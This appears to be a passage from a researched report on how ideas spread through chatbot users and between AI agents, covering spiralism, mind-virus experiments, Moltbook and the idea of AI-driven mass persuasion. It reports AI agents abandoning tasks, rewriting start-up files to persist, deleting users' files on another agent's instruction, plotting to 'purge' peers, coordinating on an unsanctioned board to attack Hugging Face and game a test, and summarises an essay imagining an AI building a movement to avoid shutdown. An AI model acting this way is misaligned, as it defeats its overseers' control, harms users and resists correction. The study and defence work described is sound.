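The three explanations are compatible. The idea could come from a model's habits, and users could spread it because they believe the model has a mind. Under the parasite theory, versions of the idea also compete, and those that spread best become more common. This requires later copies to inherit features from earlier ones.

Researchers could test for inheritance by using a seed or spore to create a persona, then comparing it with its source and with unrelated personas on the same model. If it resembled its source much more closely than it resembled the unrelated personas, the prompt would be passing on information. If not, the prompt would only be triggering a tendency the model already had. One reader compared this second possibility to prions, misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold in a way they were already capable of.

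An informal test by Lopez suggests that the coded messages, at least, carry little information. She gave several models a message made of emojis and symbols and asked what it meant. Most of the answers mentioned freedom of thought and community, but the interpretations differed widely. Kimi K2, a Chinese model, interpreted parts of the message as practical advice about taking notes, while Claude Sonnet 4 answered that it had no meaning.

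A company could test the role of training data by training two otherwise identical models, one with text about spiralism and one without. The Gemma result suggests that both would be capable of spiralism, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary user would encounter it, because Lopez knew what she was looking for.

Pierre's view suggests a different experiment, in which some users learn beforehand that the chatbot calls many other people special too. If belief in a unique, conscious partner drives the spreading, these users should post much less. But deliberately exposing people to spiralism raises ethical problems, and Lopez thought a proper warning would probably put off or protect the people who were most susceptible. Interviews with existing followers would be safer, and could at least show how many had read about the Spiral before their chatbot mentioned it.

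### How well spiralism passed between people

The reproduction number can be estimated from where followers got the idea. If 4,000 of 10,000 followers had picked it up from another follower, each follower would have converted 0.4 people on average. This method works only once an outbreak has mostly ended, because recent followers in a growing outbreak have not had time to convert anybody. Spiralism has been shrinking, so the method roughly applies.

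Lopez found that most cases arose spontaneously and that shared prompts did not always work. If most followers did not get the idea from someone else, the reproduction number was below 0.5. The main reason to doubt that most cases were spontaneous is that people may have read a spiralist post and not mentioned it. In the few full transcripts Lopez had found by September 2025, users often began with a shared prompt.

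The small audiences also suggest a low reproduction number. Lopez described many of the subreddits as having about 10 subscribers, posts only from the creator, and at most one upvote per post. If 30 out of every 100 followers started a subreddit of this size, the subreddits would have 300 subscribers in total. For the reproduction number to reach 1, one in three of those subscribers would have to become a new follower because of the subreddit. If one in twenty did, the number would be 0.15. Posts in larger forums reached more people, but moderators tended to remove them.

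SMARTmania's *AI chatboti si vymysleli vlastní víru. Misionáře si našli mezi lidmi* describes many of the accounts as writing for an audience of one. This may be partly because of the belief itself. Each chatbot told its own user that they were special, and some urged the user to become a spiritual leader, which produces many leaders and few followers. Lopez noticed that people rarely posted about anyone else's AI. Outsiders also found the writing hard to read, and the reader who made the comparison with Christianity found it "intensely, repulsively boring".

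### Usually mild, and rarely passed on

A typical case of spiralism is fairly mild on the severity scale. The user loses time, comes to believe things that are probably false, and may neglect other interests for a few months. A minority suffer much more, and the worst cases overlap with the delusional spirals that doctors have treated. If all 10,000 people in the high estimate had lost 100 days of ordinary life each, which is almost certainly an overestimate, the total would be 1 million days, a fiftieth of the harm from the invented tap-water scare.

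The size of the susceptible population is harder to judge. Very few chatbot users became spiralists, but most users never had the kind of long, personal conversation in which these personas usually appeared.

The estimate of transmission leaves out the manifestos that followers wrote for future training data. Brinsa (2026) remarks in *A Religion With No Church* that some of them seemed to preach to future datasets more than to living people. A post with no human readers could still help shape a model that later talks to millions. Lopez has recommended that AI companies remove spiralist text from their training data for this reason. Nobody has shown that the manifestos influenced a model, and the Gemma result shows that a model can produce spiralism without them.

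## Ideas that spread between AI agents

Spiralism needed people to spread it from one chatbot to the next, and most of them passed it on poorly. Ideas may be able to spread between AI agents without people. An agent is an AI model that works over many steps with tools, files and messages, and agents increasingly send messages to one another. A mind virus is an idea or goal that spreads among agents because those that adopt it pass it on.

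In laboratory tests, some mind viruses have spread well enough to keep growing. Nobody has found one that did so on a real network.

### Six agents sharing a project

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in two settings. All four researchers worked at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, or in its fellowship programme.

In the first setting, six agents share a programming project and can message each other privately. Five of them take tasks from a queue and edit common files. The sixth can only send messages, and it starts with instructions to hold and spread one of four beliefs. Two of these are harmless: a love of whales and a concern for the welfare of AI systems. The other two are that a particular country should dominate the world and that AI should dominate humans.

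To find instructions that worked, the researchers had a language model write many versions, kept the ones that spread best, and had the model write new variations of those. The versions were easy to score because a run ends quickly and leaves a record.

The researchers used each agent's private memory file to judge whether it had been infected. Near the end of a run, they told the agents that their memory was about to be wiped and gave them one last turn to write down what mattered to them. Another model then scored each file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as infection. An agent that just retold a whale story scored 1. To score 3, it had to take up the cause, for example by making its own arguments or building something for whales.

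This test is strict because a polite reply to an enthusiastic colleague doesn't count. It can also miss cases. DeepSeek V3.2 wrote nothing about AI welfare in its memory file, apparently because it handled the file poorly and not because it resisted the idea.

The harmless ideas generally spread more easily than the harmful ones. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B adopted the "AI supremacy" idea, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did not.

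Even a harmless idea could ruin the project. In one run, agents assigned a programming task instead started writing software to translate whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, which they couldn't do without email. In a run with the AI supremacy idea, Gemini agents dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos into shared files and changed a start-up file so their message would reappear.

Agents rarely tried to act outside the project. In 1 of 20 runs, they went as far as sending commands to the cloud service that hosted them, which did no damage. Hostility towards other agents was much more common. Infected agents often discussed converting or "purging" agents that had not joined, much as Xhosa believers turned on people who kept their cattle. Agents that started out uninfected also discussed this among themselves.

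The researchers also tried a version in which the first agent could reach only one other agent, which could reach the remaining four. Far fewer agents became infected. Much of the spread in the original version therefore came from the first agent persistently talking to all the others, which is closer to broadcasting than to an epidemic.

### A chain of agents that forget

The second setting tests whether an idea can spread without the agent that first promoted it. Two agents exchange messages for up to ten turns each, then lose all memory of the conversation and keep only their files. These include a file of standing instructions that each agent reads whenever it starts up and can edit, as in OpenClaw, a popular program for running agents. If the second agent has saved the idea, it later starts up again and talks to a third, and so on.

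The versions that had worked in the programming project mostly did badly here. The AI supremacy version failed to infect even the first new agent. After the researchers bred new versions for the chain, some kept their original message mostly intact for ten steps, but many became milder.

| Idea at the start | What later agents passed on |
|---|---|
| AI is superior and should dominate | Idle agents should keep things in order until humans give them a goal |
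| America should dominate the world | Agents depend on the type of computer they run on |
| AI systems deserve rights | Each agent should treat the next one as a real mind |

Papadopoulos and colleagues give two reasons for the drift. The idea blended with new agents' standing instructions to be helpful. Agents also retold the idea in their own words, and each retelling tended to make it more acceptable to a model. Aird worried that ideas would get worse as they spread because people prefer simple and striking versions, but these models' retellings moved toward inoffensive ones.

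The idea kept spreading at about the same rate even as it faded, so by the end of such a chain, agents were still passing on a message that had lost most of its point.

Drift is a weak protection, though, because a message can ask agents to copy it exactly, as most of the versions that lasted did. Copying also worked for a second type of mind virus, which tells agents to do something rather than believe something. The researchers tested four actions: advertising a cryptocurrency in a text file, secretly tagging a programmer's work, deleting a user's files, and running a program from an unknown source. All four spread through chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and chains of Gemini 3 Flash agents.

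Resistance to a harmful ideology therefore didn't guarantee resistance to a harmful action:

| Model | AI supremacy idea | Action viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Resistant | Susceptible |
| GPT-5.4 | Resistant | About as susceptible as Haiku |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Resistant | Resistant |

This is probably because a harmful action is easier to disguise than a harmful claim. The successful messages presented deleting files, for example, as routine tidying, but "AI should rule over humans" is harder to make look harmless. So harmless ideas have an advantage mainly when the model can detect the harmful ones.

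The researchers bred the viruses on Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku, which puts those two models at a disadvantage. But they also tried to breed one against Sonnet 4.6 and failed. Even when they wrote the instructions directly into Sonnet's file, it deleted them and warned the other agent.

In a longer test of 20 steps, copying errors built up, and some altered versions of two of the viruses infected new agents more often than the originals. One successful change added a growing list of the agents that had already passed the message on, which made the message look trustworthy. The messages met Dennett's three conditions for evolution because they varied, later copies inherited the changes, and some changes helped the messages spread. The test was artificial, since between steps the researchers erased every file except the standing instructions, but it is clearer evidence of inheritance than anyone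 has for spiralism.

Many of the evolved messages also sounded like spiralism, with talk of resonance, consciousness and surviving the loss of memory. Most of the models tested wrote this way as soon as the researchers asked for an idea that spreads, so selection was not the main cause. Removing this language made the harmful ideologies spread less well on average, but some versions still spread well without it.

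### How many contacts an idea needs

Suppose that each agent an infected agent meets adopts the idea with probability *p*. The reproduction number is then the number of agents it meets multiplied by *p*, and this is above 1 only if

*contacts > 1/p*

The chain experiments with action viruses give two values of *p*, depending on where the infected agent had stored the message.

| Where the agent stored the message | *p* | Contacts needed (1/*p*) |
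|---|---|---|
| In its standing instructions | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| In some other file | 0.17 | 5.9 |

An agent of the first kind that meets two others infects 1.1 of them on average, so the virus spreads. An agent of the second kind infects only 0.85 on average even when it meets five, so the virus dies out. This is mostly because agents often overlooked a message in an ordinary file when they next became active. Whether to let agents rewrite their own standing instructions is therefore an important design choice.

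A mixed population is harder to infect. If half of all agents ran an immune model, *p* would fall from 0.55 to 0.275, and each infected agent would need an average of 3.6 contacts to infect one other. If nine in ten were immune, it would need about 18. But when a company runs thousands of copies of one susceptible model, a message that infects one copy will probably infect most of them.

Agents could also spread an idea far faster than people can. If agents wake every four hours and meet one new agent each time, with *p* at 0.5, the number infected grows by half at every meeting, or about elevenfold a day. A single infected agent becomes a million in under six days. By comparison, the invented creed whose adopters each converted 1.2 people took 14 weeks to reach fewer than 600,000. The calculation for agents assumes that the supply of susceptible agents is endless and that nobody notices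 the spread.

The rule may be wrong to treat every meeting as a separate chance for an idea to spread. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told small language models that some number of their ten peers had accepted a claim about tomorrow's temperature in Boston, and measured how likely the models were to accept it too. The models almost never accepted the claim when the number of peers was below a certain threshold, and almost always did when it was above. For one plausible claim, the threshold was three peers if they were experts and more than nine if they were unreliable.

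If agents behave like this, a lone believer could meet a hundred others one at a time and convert none, while a few believers in a close group could convert everyone around them. In simulated networks of 30 agents, a borderline claim reached an average of 67% of agents when the networks were tightly clustered and 43% when the links were mostly random.

A shared belief was also hard to remove. Banerjee and Moghaddas fixed the belief in some agents until the rest agreed, then gradually withdrew this pressure, and the population kept the belief. These were small, old models answering one-word questions, so the exact figures mean little for current agents. But Papadopoulos and colleagues expect a similar problem with mind viruses. Once many agents are infected, somebody would have to reset nearly all of them at once, or any left infected could reinfect the rest.

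### A short warning

The best defence in these experiments was a single paragraph added to the agents' standing instructions. It explained that some ideas promote their own spread, and told agents to refuse any request that asked them both to do something and to pass the request on. None of the four action viruses spread among agents that had read this paragraph. Some of these agents persuaded the infected one to clean up its own file.

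The researchers then tried to breed viruses that could get past the warning. They tested more than 150 versions on Claude Haiku 4.5, and none got further than the first new agent.

The warning probably works so well because it alerts agents to open requests to spread a message, and every successful virus in the study contained one. It might not stop an idea that agents would choose to share without being asked, or a message that made a model ignore its instructions altogether. The breeding method was unlikely to find subtle ideas like these.

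Having a task also gave agents some protection, because they often focused on it and did not pass the message on. Agents with blank instructions and no task were the easiest to infect. Agents also trusted a message less if they thought it came through a social network.

### Moltbook and its religion

The closest thing to a field test began on 28 January 2026, when a Reddit-style social network called Moltbook opened for AI agents. People could watch but were not supposed to post. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought the company, and Moltbook eventually claimed about 2.8 million registered agents. Far fewer were active, about 185,000 in the data analysed in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026).

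Within two days the site had a religion called Crustafarianism. Fortune (2026) reported that it drew its symbols from lobsters and the shedding of shells, and that it had five tenets and a scripture called "The Book of Molt". ForkLog quotes an owner who claimed that an agent had designed the whole faith overnight and that it had 43 prophets by morning. Other posts contained claims of consciousness or talk of overthrowing humans, and screenshots of them alarmed many people.

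In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to estimate how much of this came from the agents themselves. OpenClaw agents normally wake up on a schedule, every four hours or more, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals. An owner who tells it to post breaks the pattern. Li measured irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap. For example, a standard deviation of one hour and an average gap of four hours give 0.25. Li treated accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as influenced by humans.

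Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% looked autonomous, 54.8% looked human-influenced, and the rest were unclear. Li also traced six viral themes, and none began with a clearly autonomous account. The account that founded the religion Crustafarianism posted irregularly. The religion's share of posts fell from 0.51% to 0.18% after a security breach shut the site for 44 hours and owners had to log their agents in again.

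These percentages are uncertain. Nobody knows which posts people prompted, so Li could not check the method against known cases, and 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify. An agent might also post irregularly because its software crashed.

Li's main evidence comes from the shutdown. Accounts with irregular timing made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours after the restart, which fits the idea that people were behind them. But Li explains a high share of regular accounts over the next few days by saying that those agents did not need a manual login, while stating elsewhere that every agent needed one.

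The general conclusion is still plausible because other evidence supports it. Li cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 people controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook then claimed to have, and reporters who found that a flaw let outsiders post as any agent. Four accounts, probably run by one operator, wrote almost a third of the comments in Li's early data.

Even if a person started Crustafarianism, agents could have spread it. Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for this kind of spread in 1.4 million Moltbook posts. After removing a large spam campaign, they found about 2,000 posts, by some 400 authors, that seemed designed to start a mind virus. In almost every case, one account or a small group did nearly all the posting, and when it stopped, so did everyone else. Some agents acted on one invitation to post in a certain forum and copy the invitation into everything they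 wrote afterwards, but there is no sign that their posts recruited anybody else.

Crustafarianism was the only partial exception. Other agents kept posting about the religion briefly after its main promoter slowed down, though people who had heard of it may have prompted some of those agents. The religion also offered a program that replaced an agent's standing instructions with the church's own, but other agents recommended the program in fewer than ten posts.

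The agents generally seem to have had little influence on each other. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that they did not become more alike through contact or adapt to feedback. But *The Moltbook Files* (2026) cites research in which agents shifted towards the kind of content that got upvotes.

The agents did copy each other's words. *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (2026) identified 10,323 chains of copying on the site, 97% of them made up of phrases or memes. Repeated exposure made copying more likely, but each further exposure added less. Banerjee and Moghaddas found the opposite pattern, in which models changed their positions only after exposure to several peers. Both results may be right, because repeating a phrase takes less conviction than accepting a claim.

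Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a private copy of Moltbook and tried to breed a virus that could spread through its posts. Some posts infected an agent, but the agent then wrote about the idea in its own words, surrounded by other topics, and the next agent ignored it. The researchers got further only by adding a conventional malicious program that rewrote an agent's instructions directly. The infection, now driven mostly by that program, passed from one agent to the next in about 60% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4.

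### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board, although the company had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

This was mostly coordination. Many of the agents faced the same problem, a test they could not pass honestly, so newcomers already had a reason to join and did not need persuasion. METR also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers".

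Agents on the board did spread one false belief, that the test's scoring system would check how they had reached their answers. They told new arrivals this, and it shaped much of what the group did. But some agents had drawn the same conclusion from a published paper about the test, so the agreement came partly from a shared source.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, propose that the incident worked like an epidemic, in which one agent finds an unsafe strategy by chance and others pick it up. They acknowledge that their experiments do not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak.

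### How the harm could reach people

An infected agent does not starve or lose friends, so Kulveit's limit on very harmful ideas hardly applies. Such ideas could harm people through the work agents do for them, what agents write to them, and the training of later models.

The strongest evidence concerns the agents' work. In the programming project, infected agents abandoned their assigned tasks, and in the chain, agents deleted a user's files because another agent told them to in a message. All of this happened on test machines.

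Wu and colleagues studied a single handover, giving four models 20 tasks and recording how often they did something prohibited. The rate was 0 to 5% on normal tasks, but 40 to 95% when a model took over unsafe work already under way and was told to continue. The latter rate was 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when the researchers asked for the same harmful action directly. The researchers created the unfinished work with a modified model, so the result shows how agents respond when they take over unsafe work, but not how often they would receive it.

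A company would probably notice if its agents stopped working, and reset them. Mind viruses therefore face their own version of the trade-off between harm and spread, and are more likely to spread if they let the agent keep doing its job while it also does something else. The secret tagging of a programmer's files was a mild example.

Attackers may often not need a mind virus. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that flooding everyone with automated posts is easier on an open site such as Moltbook, and that taking over a single agent may be enough where agents share one machine. A virus would be most useful inside a large organisation, where the agent with access to payments or passwords might deal only with other agents.

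The evidence that infected agents would influence people through their writing is less direct. To check whether agents had adopted an idea, the researchers asked them questions that a user might ask. When asked for tips on shutting down a group of outdated agents, one agent with the AI welfare idea replied that it was not the right one to advise on this. Another agent, which had the idea of Chinese dominance, was asked for help arguing against a friend who thought China was superior, and it defended the friend's view. So an idea that one agent gets from another can change what it tells a user.

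However, a model was playing the user, and no study has followed an idea from agent to agent and then into a person's beliefs. The persuasion experiments with conspiracy theories suggest that the last step is possible. Some people took Moltbook posts as signs of machine consciousness, and Li mentions a related cryptocurrency that rose 1,800%. But if Li is right, the ideas in those posts mostly started with people, and the agents made them look more impressive.

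The third route is through training data, and some spiralist manifestos also seemed to be written for this purpose. An idea could reappear in a later model without any agent passing it on directly, so it would survive a reset of every existing agent. Banerjee and Moghaddas cite an estimate that roughly a third of newly published web text is written by AI or with its help, so there is AI-written text for later models to train on. Papadopoulos and colleagues name this route but did not test it. As in the test proposed for spiralism, researchers could train two otherwise identical models, one with infected agents' writing and one without, to see whether the writing passes the idea on.

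## Would harmful ideas be easier for an AI than physical weapons?

Even a mind virus that passes between AI agents consists mostly of text, which an AI can write almost for free. A weapon requires materials, equipment and practical skill. It is therefore tempting to conclude that an AI could damage a society more easily with harmful ideas than by physical means. The argument has five steps:

1. Text needs no materials and no laboratory.
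2. An AI can try an idea on real or simulated readers and quickly improve it.
3. The means of delivery already exist, since the largest chatbots have more than a billion users.
4. Most speech is legal, and it is hard to trace harm back to a particular message.
5. No human accomplice has to know what is happening.

All five points are at least partly true, and together they make a good case that an attack using harmful ideas is easier to attempt than one using physical weapons. They don't show that a catastrophe is easier to cause this way, because none of them includes an idea that reliably does severe harm to many people.

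### What laboratory work demands

The best evidence on how much AI helps beginners with laboratory work comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 beginners eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with safety filters off.

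AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts had expected 27%, and skilled forecasters 12%.

AI may still have helped. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the intermediate steps. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people finished the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

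Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. The models' mistakes also mattered. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) analysed the participants' conversations and also found frequent wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so a new trial might well find a larger effect. Anthropic judged in its September 2026 *System Card* that its latest models could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known weapon, but could not replace rare experts.

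The trial also left out equipping a laboratory, obtaining materials and combining the tasks into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of the job. In an article for METR (2026), one of the trial's authors writes that the trial directly tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. It did not test how much AI helps teams of experts.

AI helps beginners far more when the whole task takes place on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on such tasks as novices with only the internet. This contrast supports the first step of the argument, because a person or an AI can write and publish an idea entirely on a computer, while an AI would need people or robots to do anything in a laboratory. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological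 Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself.

### Improving an idea by trial and error

An AI could test ideas on a scale that no human propagandist could match. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes a "malicious AI swarm", a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work towards a shared goal with little human oversight, and adapt to how people respond. A swarm might run millions of small A/B tests, showing different people different versions of a message and keeping the more successful one.

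This works well for some goals and badly for others. A common rule of thumb gives the number of readers needed to detect a difference between two versions:

*Readers per version = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²*

Here *p* is the average rate at which readers respond and *d* is the difference between the two rates. If 10% of readers share one version and 11% share the other, the test needs about 15,000 readers per version, which a busy network could supply in minutes. If one version seriously harms 1 reader in 100,000 and the other harms 2 in 100,000, the test needs 2.4 million readers per version. The harm might also take weeks to develop, and somebody would have to find out about it.

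An AI could make an idea more attractive much faster than it could make it more damaging. Training chatbots on thumbs-up ratings has the same limitation. Simulated readers would respond at once, but the AI would still need many real cases of harm to check the simulation's accuracy.

Selection for attention can still increase harm as a side effect if the frightening part of an idea is also what makes it spread, as in Dawkins's example of hell fire.

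### Reaching people and affecting them

A company that runs a popular chatbot could put an idea in front of hundreds of millions of people within days. An outsider would have to tamper with the company's model or rely on social media accounts.

Large social media campaigns can have little effect. In 2016, Russia's Internet Research Agency ran a covert operation on Twitter. According to Schroeder and colleagues, 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and the operation had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They caution that it may still have partly succeeded, because the agency also wanted to spread distrust. They also think AI could overcome some of the operation's limits, because it relied on people, who could adjust it only slowly.

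An AI swarm could map a social network, pick out vulnerable communities and write to each in that community's style. It could also create what Schroeder and colleagues call a synthetic consensus, in which a single operator controls many apparently unrelated accounts that all agree. A reader who sees fifty such accounts may mistake them for fifty independent opinions.

In *Brain dump on the diversity of AI risk*, the AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein fears that a future AI could generate the text, sound and video that it predicts will affect a particular person most, whereas today's feeds choose from existing posts. He asks readers to recall the breathless feeling of instant attraction to a stranger, then to imagine that every website they load shows someone who makes them feel that way and tells them to drink Coca-Cola. He expects the social effects to be far more powerful than those of current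 online manipulation.

The persuasion experiments hardly test this. Personal information added little in them, but the chatbots used only text and knew only a few facts about each person.

Content made for one person also spreads poorly to others, as was the case with Allan Brooks's delusion. Anyone trying to harm a whole population this way would have to keep producing new content for each person, and would fail as soon as they lost access to those people.

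### Law, tracing and accomplices

Publishing a harmful idea is usually legal, whereas gathering materials for a weapon may be a crime long before anyone is hurt. However, fraud and incitement are crimes in many countries. *The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, an essay posted online in 2025, argues that democracies' reluctance to regulate speech could protect a dangerous movement while it grows.

Tracing a harmful message to its source is also hard. Platforms usually detect coordinated accounts by looking for similar behaviour, but a swarm of AI accounts can vary its wording and posting times. Real protest movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts, so a detector strict enough to catch every swarm would also flag many ordinary people. Showing that a message harmed a particular person is even harder, as the disputes over chatbots and psychosis illustrate. This protects an attacker,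 but an AI that can't tell which messages hurt people will also struggle to write more harmful ones.

Some attackers may not need secrecy. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some would welcome being discovered, because people who learn that much of what they read is fake may stop trusting what is real.

The fifth step is mostly right. A weapon often requires suppliers and helpers, any of whom might report it, while people can spread an idea without knowing where it came from. Some spiralists passed on encoded messages that they probably could not read. But once an idea is damaging a whole country, its opponents can see it and organise against it, even if its origin is still secret.

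### An AI that chooses influence

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* imagines an AI, nicknamed Toddler Shoggoth, that works through the argument itself. It understands history and psychology extremely well but can run only in a large data centre. It has long-term goals that it can't pursue if people shut it down, so it refuses any plan with even a small chance of provoking them.

The AI cannot rely on seizing physical infrastructure, because a secret drone factory or biological laboratory would at some point be big enough for people to notice but too small for the AI to win a fight. Persuading a few company executives would not be enough either, because a legislature, a foreign government or an angry public could still intervene. The AI therefore tries to make as many people as possible want to keep it running.

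It does this with messages that each audience understands differently. The most devoted followers see a sacred being. More sceptical people see a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between humanity and AI. The most powerful people find a colder message: "You can’t win—so help us and join the ride". Each group has a reason not to correct the one below it. As the movement grows, politicians and businesses start to serve it, and society relaxes its limits on what the AI may do.

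The essay mainly argues that an AI can obey every rule society sets and still escape control by changing the values those rules depend on. It proposes that developers train AI to respect a society's right to choose its own values, as well as its rules.

Such a plan works only if the AI is persuasive enough to build a mass movement long before it can take over by force. The essay accepts that this gap might be short. It also assumes that one AI, or one coordinated group of AIs, is far ahead of the rest, because otherwise rivals could expose the plan or start their own movements.

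The essay gives no data for its guess that 25 to 30% of the public readily adopt fanatical new beliefs. A quarter of the 800 million people who used ChatGPT weekly in 2025 would be 200 million, 20,000 times Lopez's highest estimate for the number of spiralists. Spiralism was probably an accident, so a deliberate campaign might attract many more people, but reaching 200 million would take a very large increase.

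The campaign to save GPT-4o gives the scenario some support, because it shows that a small, devoted group may be enough to delay a shutdown, although the delay lasted only six months.

Influence may also be less safe for an AI than the essay suggests. Even if an AI could always find some low-risk way to shift beliefs slightly, as the essay argues, the small risks would add up over a long campaign. If people had a 0.5% chance of discovering the plan each month, they would have a 45% chance of discovering it within ten years (1 − 0.995¹²⁰). The monthly risk would fall only if the AI gained protectors faster than it attracted suspicion.

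### Misuse, pursuit of a goal and accident

The Cocoon scenario involves an AI with a plan of its own. A person could instead use an obedient AI to spread a harmful idea, or a company could release a product that unintentionally harms people. The argument about ease applies differently to each of these three cases.

For misuse, the main difference between ideas and weapons may be how many people have a motive to use them. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that successful biological attacks are extremely rare, partly because the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the expertise. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI will supply it. Far more people want to change minds, including advertisers, political parties and religious movements, so attempts at mass persuasion with AI will be far more common than attempts at mass killing.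 Most will not be meant to cause severe harm, but some may cause it anyway.

A group could also use persuasive AI on its own members. The group might not grow much, but it might become much harder to leave, because the AI would answer every doubt immediately and with a good argument. An ideology with better AI tools than its rivals could then outlast them, even if its claims were false.

An AI pursuing a goal may be harder to stop than a human propagandist, since it could work continuously and adapt to people's responses. But it would also risk more if discovered, because its developer could shut it down. A commenter on the Cocoon essay thought the danger didn't require an AI with its own aims, and expected at least one AI company to use its models to turn public opinion in the company's favour.

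The strongest evidence of harm from chatbots comes from accidents. OpenAI did not intend ChatGPT to encourage delusions, and nobody secretly tested messages to find the most damaging one. Only the third step of the argument, delivery, was essential. A company that discovers such an accident can usually correct it, since a faulty product does not try to evade its maker. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) uses "accident" more broadly, to include cases where an AI competently pursues a bad goal that no human intended. That grouping makes sense for assigning blame, but it hides the fact that a faulty product is usually easier to correct than an AI pursuing such a goal.

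### Why minds are hard to attack

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are harder to fool than most of us think. They compare what they hear with what they already believe, and they give little weight to claims from strangers who have not earned their trust. Evolution gives a reason to expect this. If a short conversation with a stranger could easily make people act against their own interests, others would have exploited that weakness long ago, and people who resisted would have done better.

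*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* replies that a salesman is the wrong comparison because a capable AI will be right so often that people will have good reason to trust it. Suppose an assistant gives its user 10,000 correct answers and then one harmful falsehood that the user can't check. A user who had distrusted it from the start would have lost all the correct answers to avoid the falsehood. The evolutionary argument also has little bearing on a companion that someone has talked to every day for a year.

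This reply is strong for beliefs people can hold without giving up much. It is weaker for severe harm, because people tend to question advice to stop eating or give away their savings, even from a trusted source. An AI that gave many people such advice would soon lose the trust it depended on. The Xhosa did follow a ruinous instruction, but they did so during a cattle epidemic and with their king's backing.

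People also respond to the same idea in very different ways, as readers of Roko's basilisk did. The layered messages in the Cocoon scenario are meant to solve this problem for an AI seeking support, which can take many forms. An attacker seeking a specific kind of harm would have far less control over the result.

People can also use AI to counter harmful ideas. In the conspiracy experiments, AI was about as good at lowering belief as at raising it, so a defender with similar tools should be able to undo much of the damage. Sohl-Dickstein proposes filters that rewrite what a person is about to see to remove manipulation while keeping the information. Schroeder and colleagues suggest "AI shields" that label or hide posts likely to come from a swarm.

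However, they doubt that well-meaning swarms could cancel out malicious ones. Social media tends to reward outrage and fear, which manipulators can use freely, while honest groups cannot impersonate people or lie to them. Attackers might also train a swarm to trick the shields into approving its posts and flagging its opponents' posts.

METR notes that a company can withdraw a harmful model that runs on its own servers, or tighten its safeguards. Even popular models can be withdrawn suddenly. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to those two models stopped on 12 June 2026 after a US government export-control directive, though the directive was not a response to harmful ideas. But nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on other people's computers.

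Withdrawing the model also doesn't make people give up an idea they have adopted, or remove it from the web. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that copies articles across hundreds of sites with few human visitors, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. If that works, an idea left on the web could return in a later model.

### Easy to attempt, hard to make catastrophic

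An attempt can be easy without being likely to cause a catastrophe. As an invented example, suppose that a weapon requires five steps to succeed in sequence, and that each has a 50% chance. The chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A harmful idea requires only publication, which almost always works. If the idea reaches 100 million people and seriously harms one in 100,000 of them, it seriously harms 1,000 people.

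| | Invented weapon | Invented idea |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that must succeed | 5 | 1 |
| Chance of doing serious harm | 3% | Nearly 100% |
| People harmed if it works | 100,000 die | 1,000 |
| Days lost per person harmed | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Days lost if it works | 1 billion | 1 million |
| Average days lost per attempt | 31 million | 1 million |

The idea is about 32 times as likely to do serious harm, but an average attempt with the weapon causes the loss of 31 times as many days. Different numbers could easily reverse the second result. If the idea harmed one person in 1,000 instead of one in 100,000, it would do about three times as much damage as the average attempt with the weapon.

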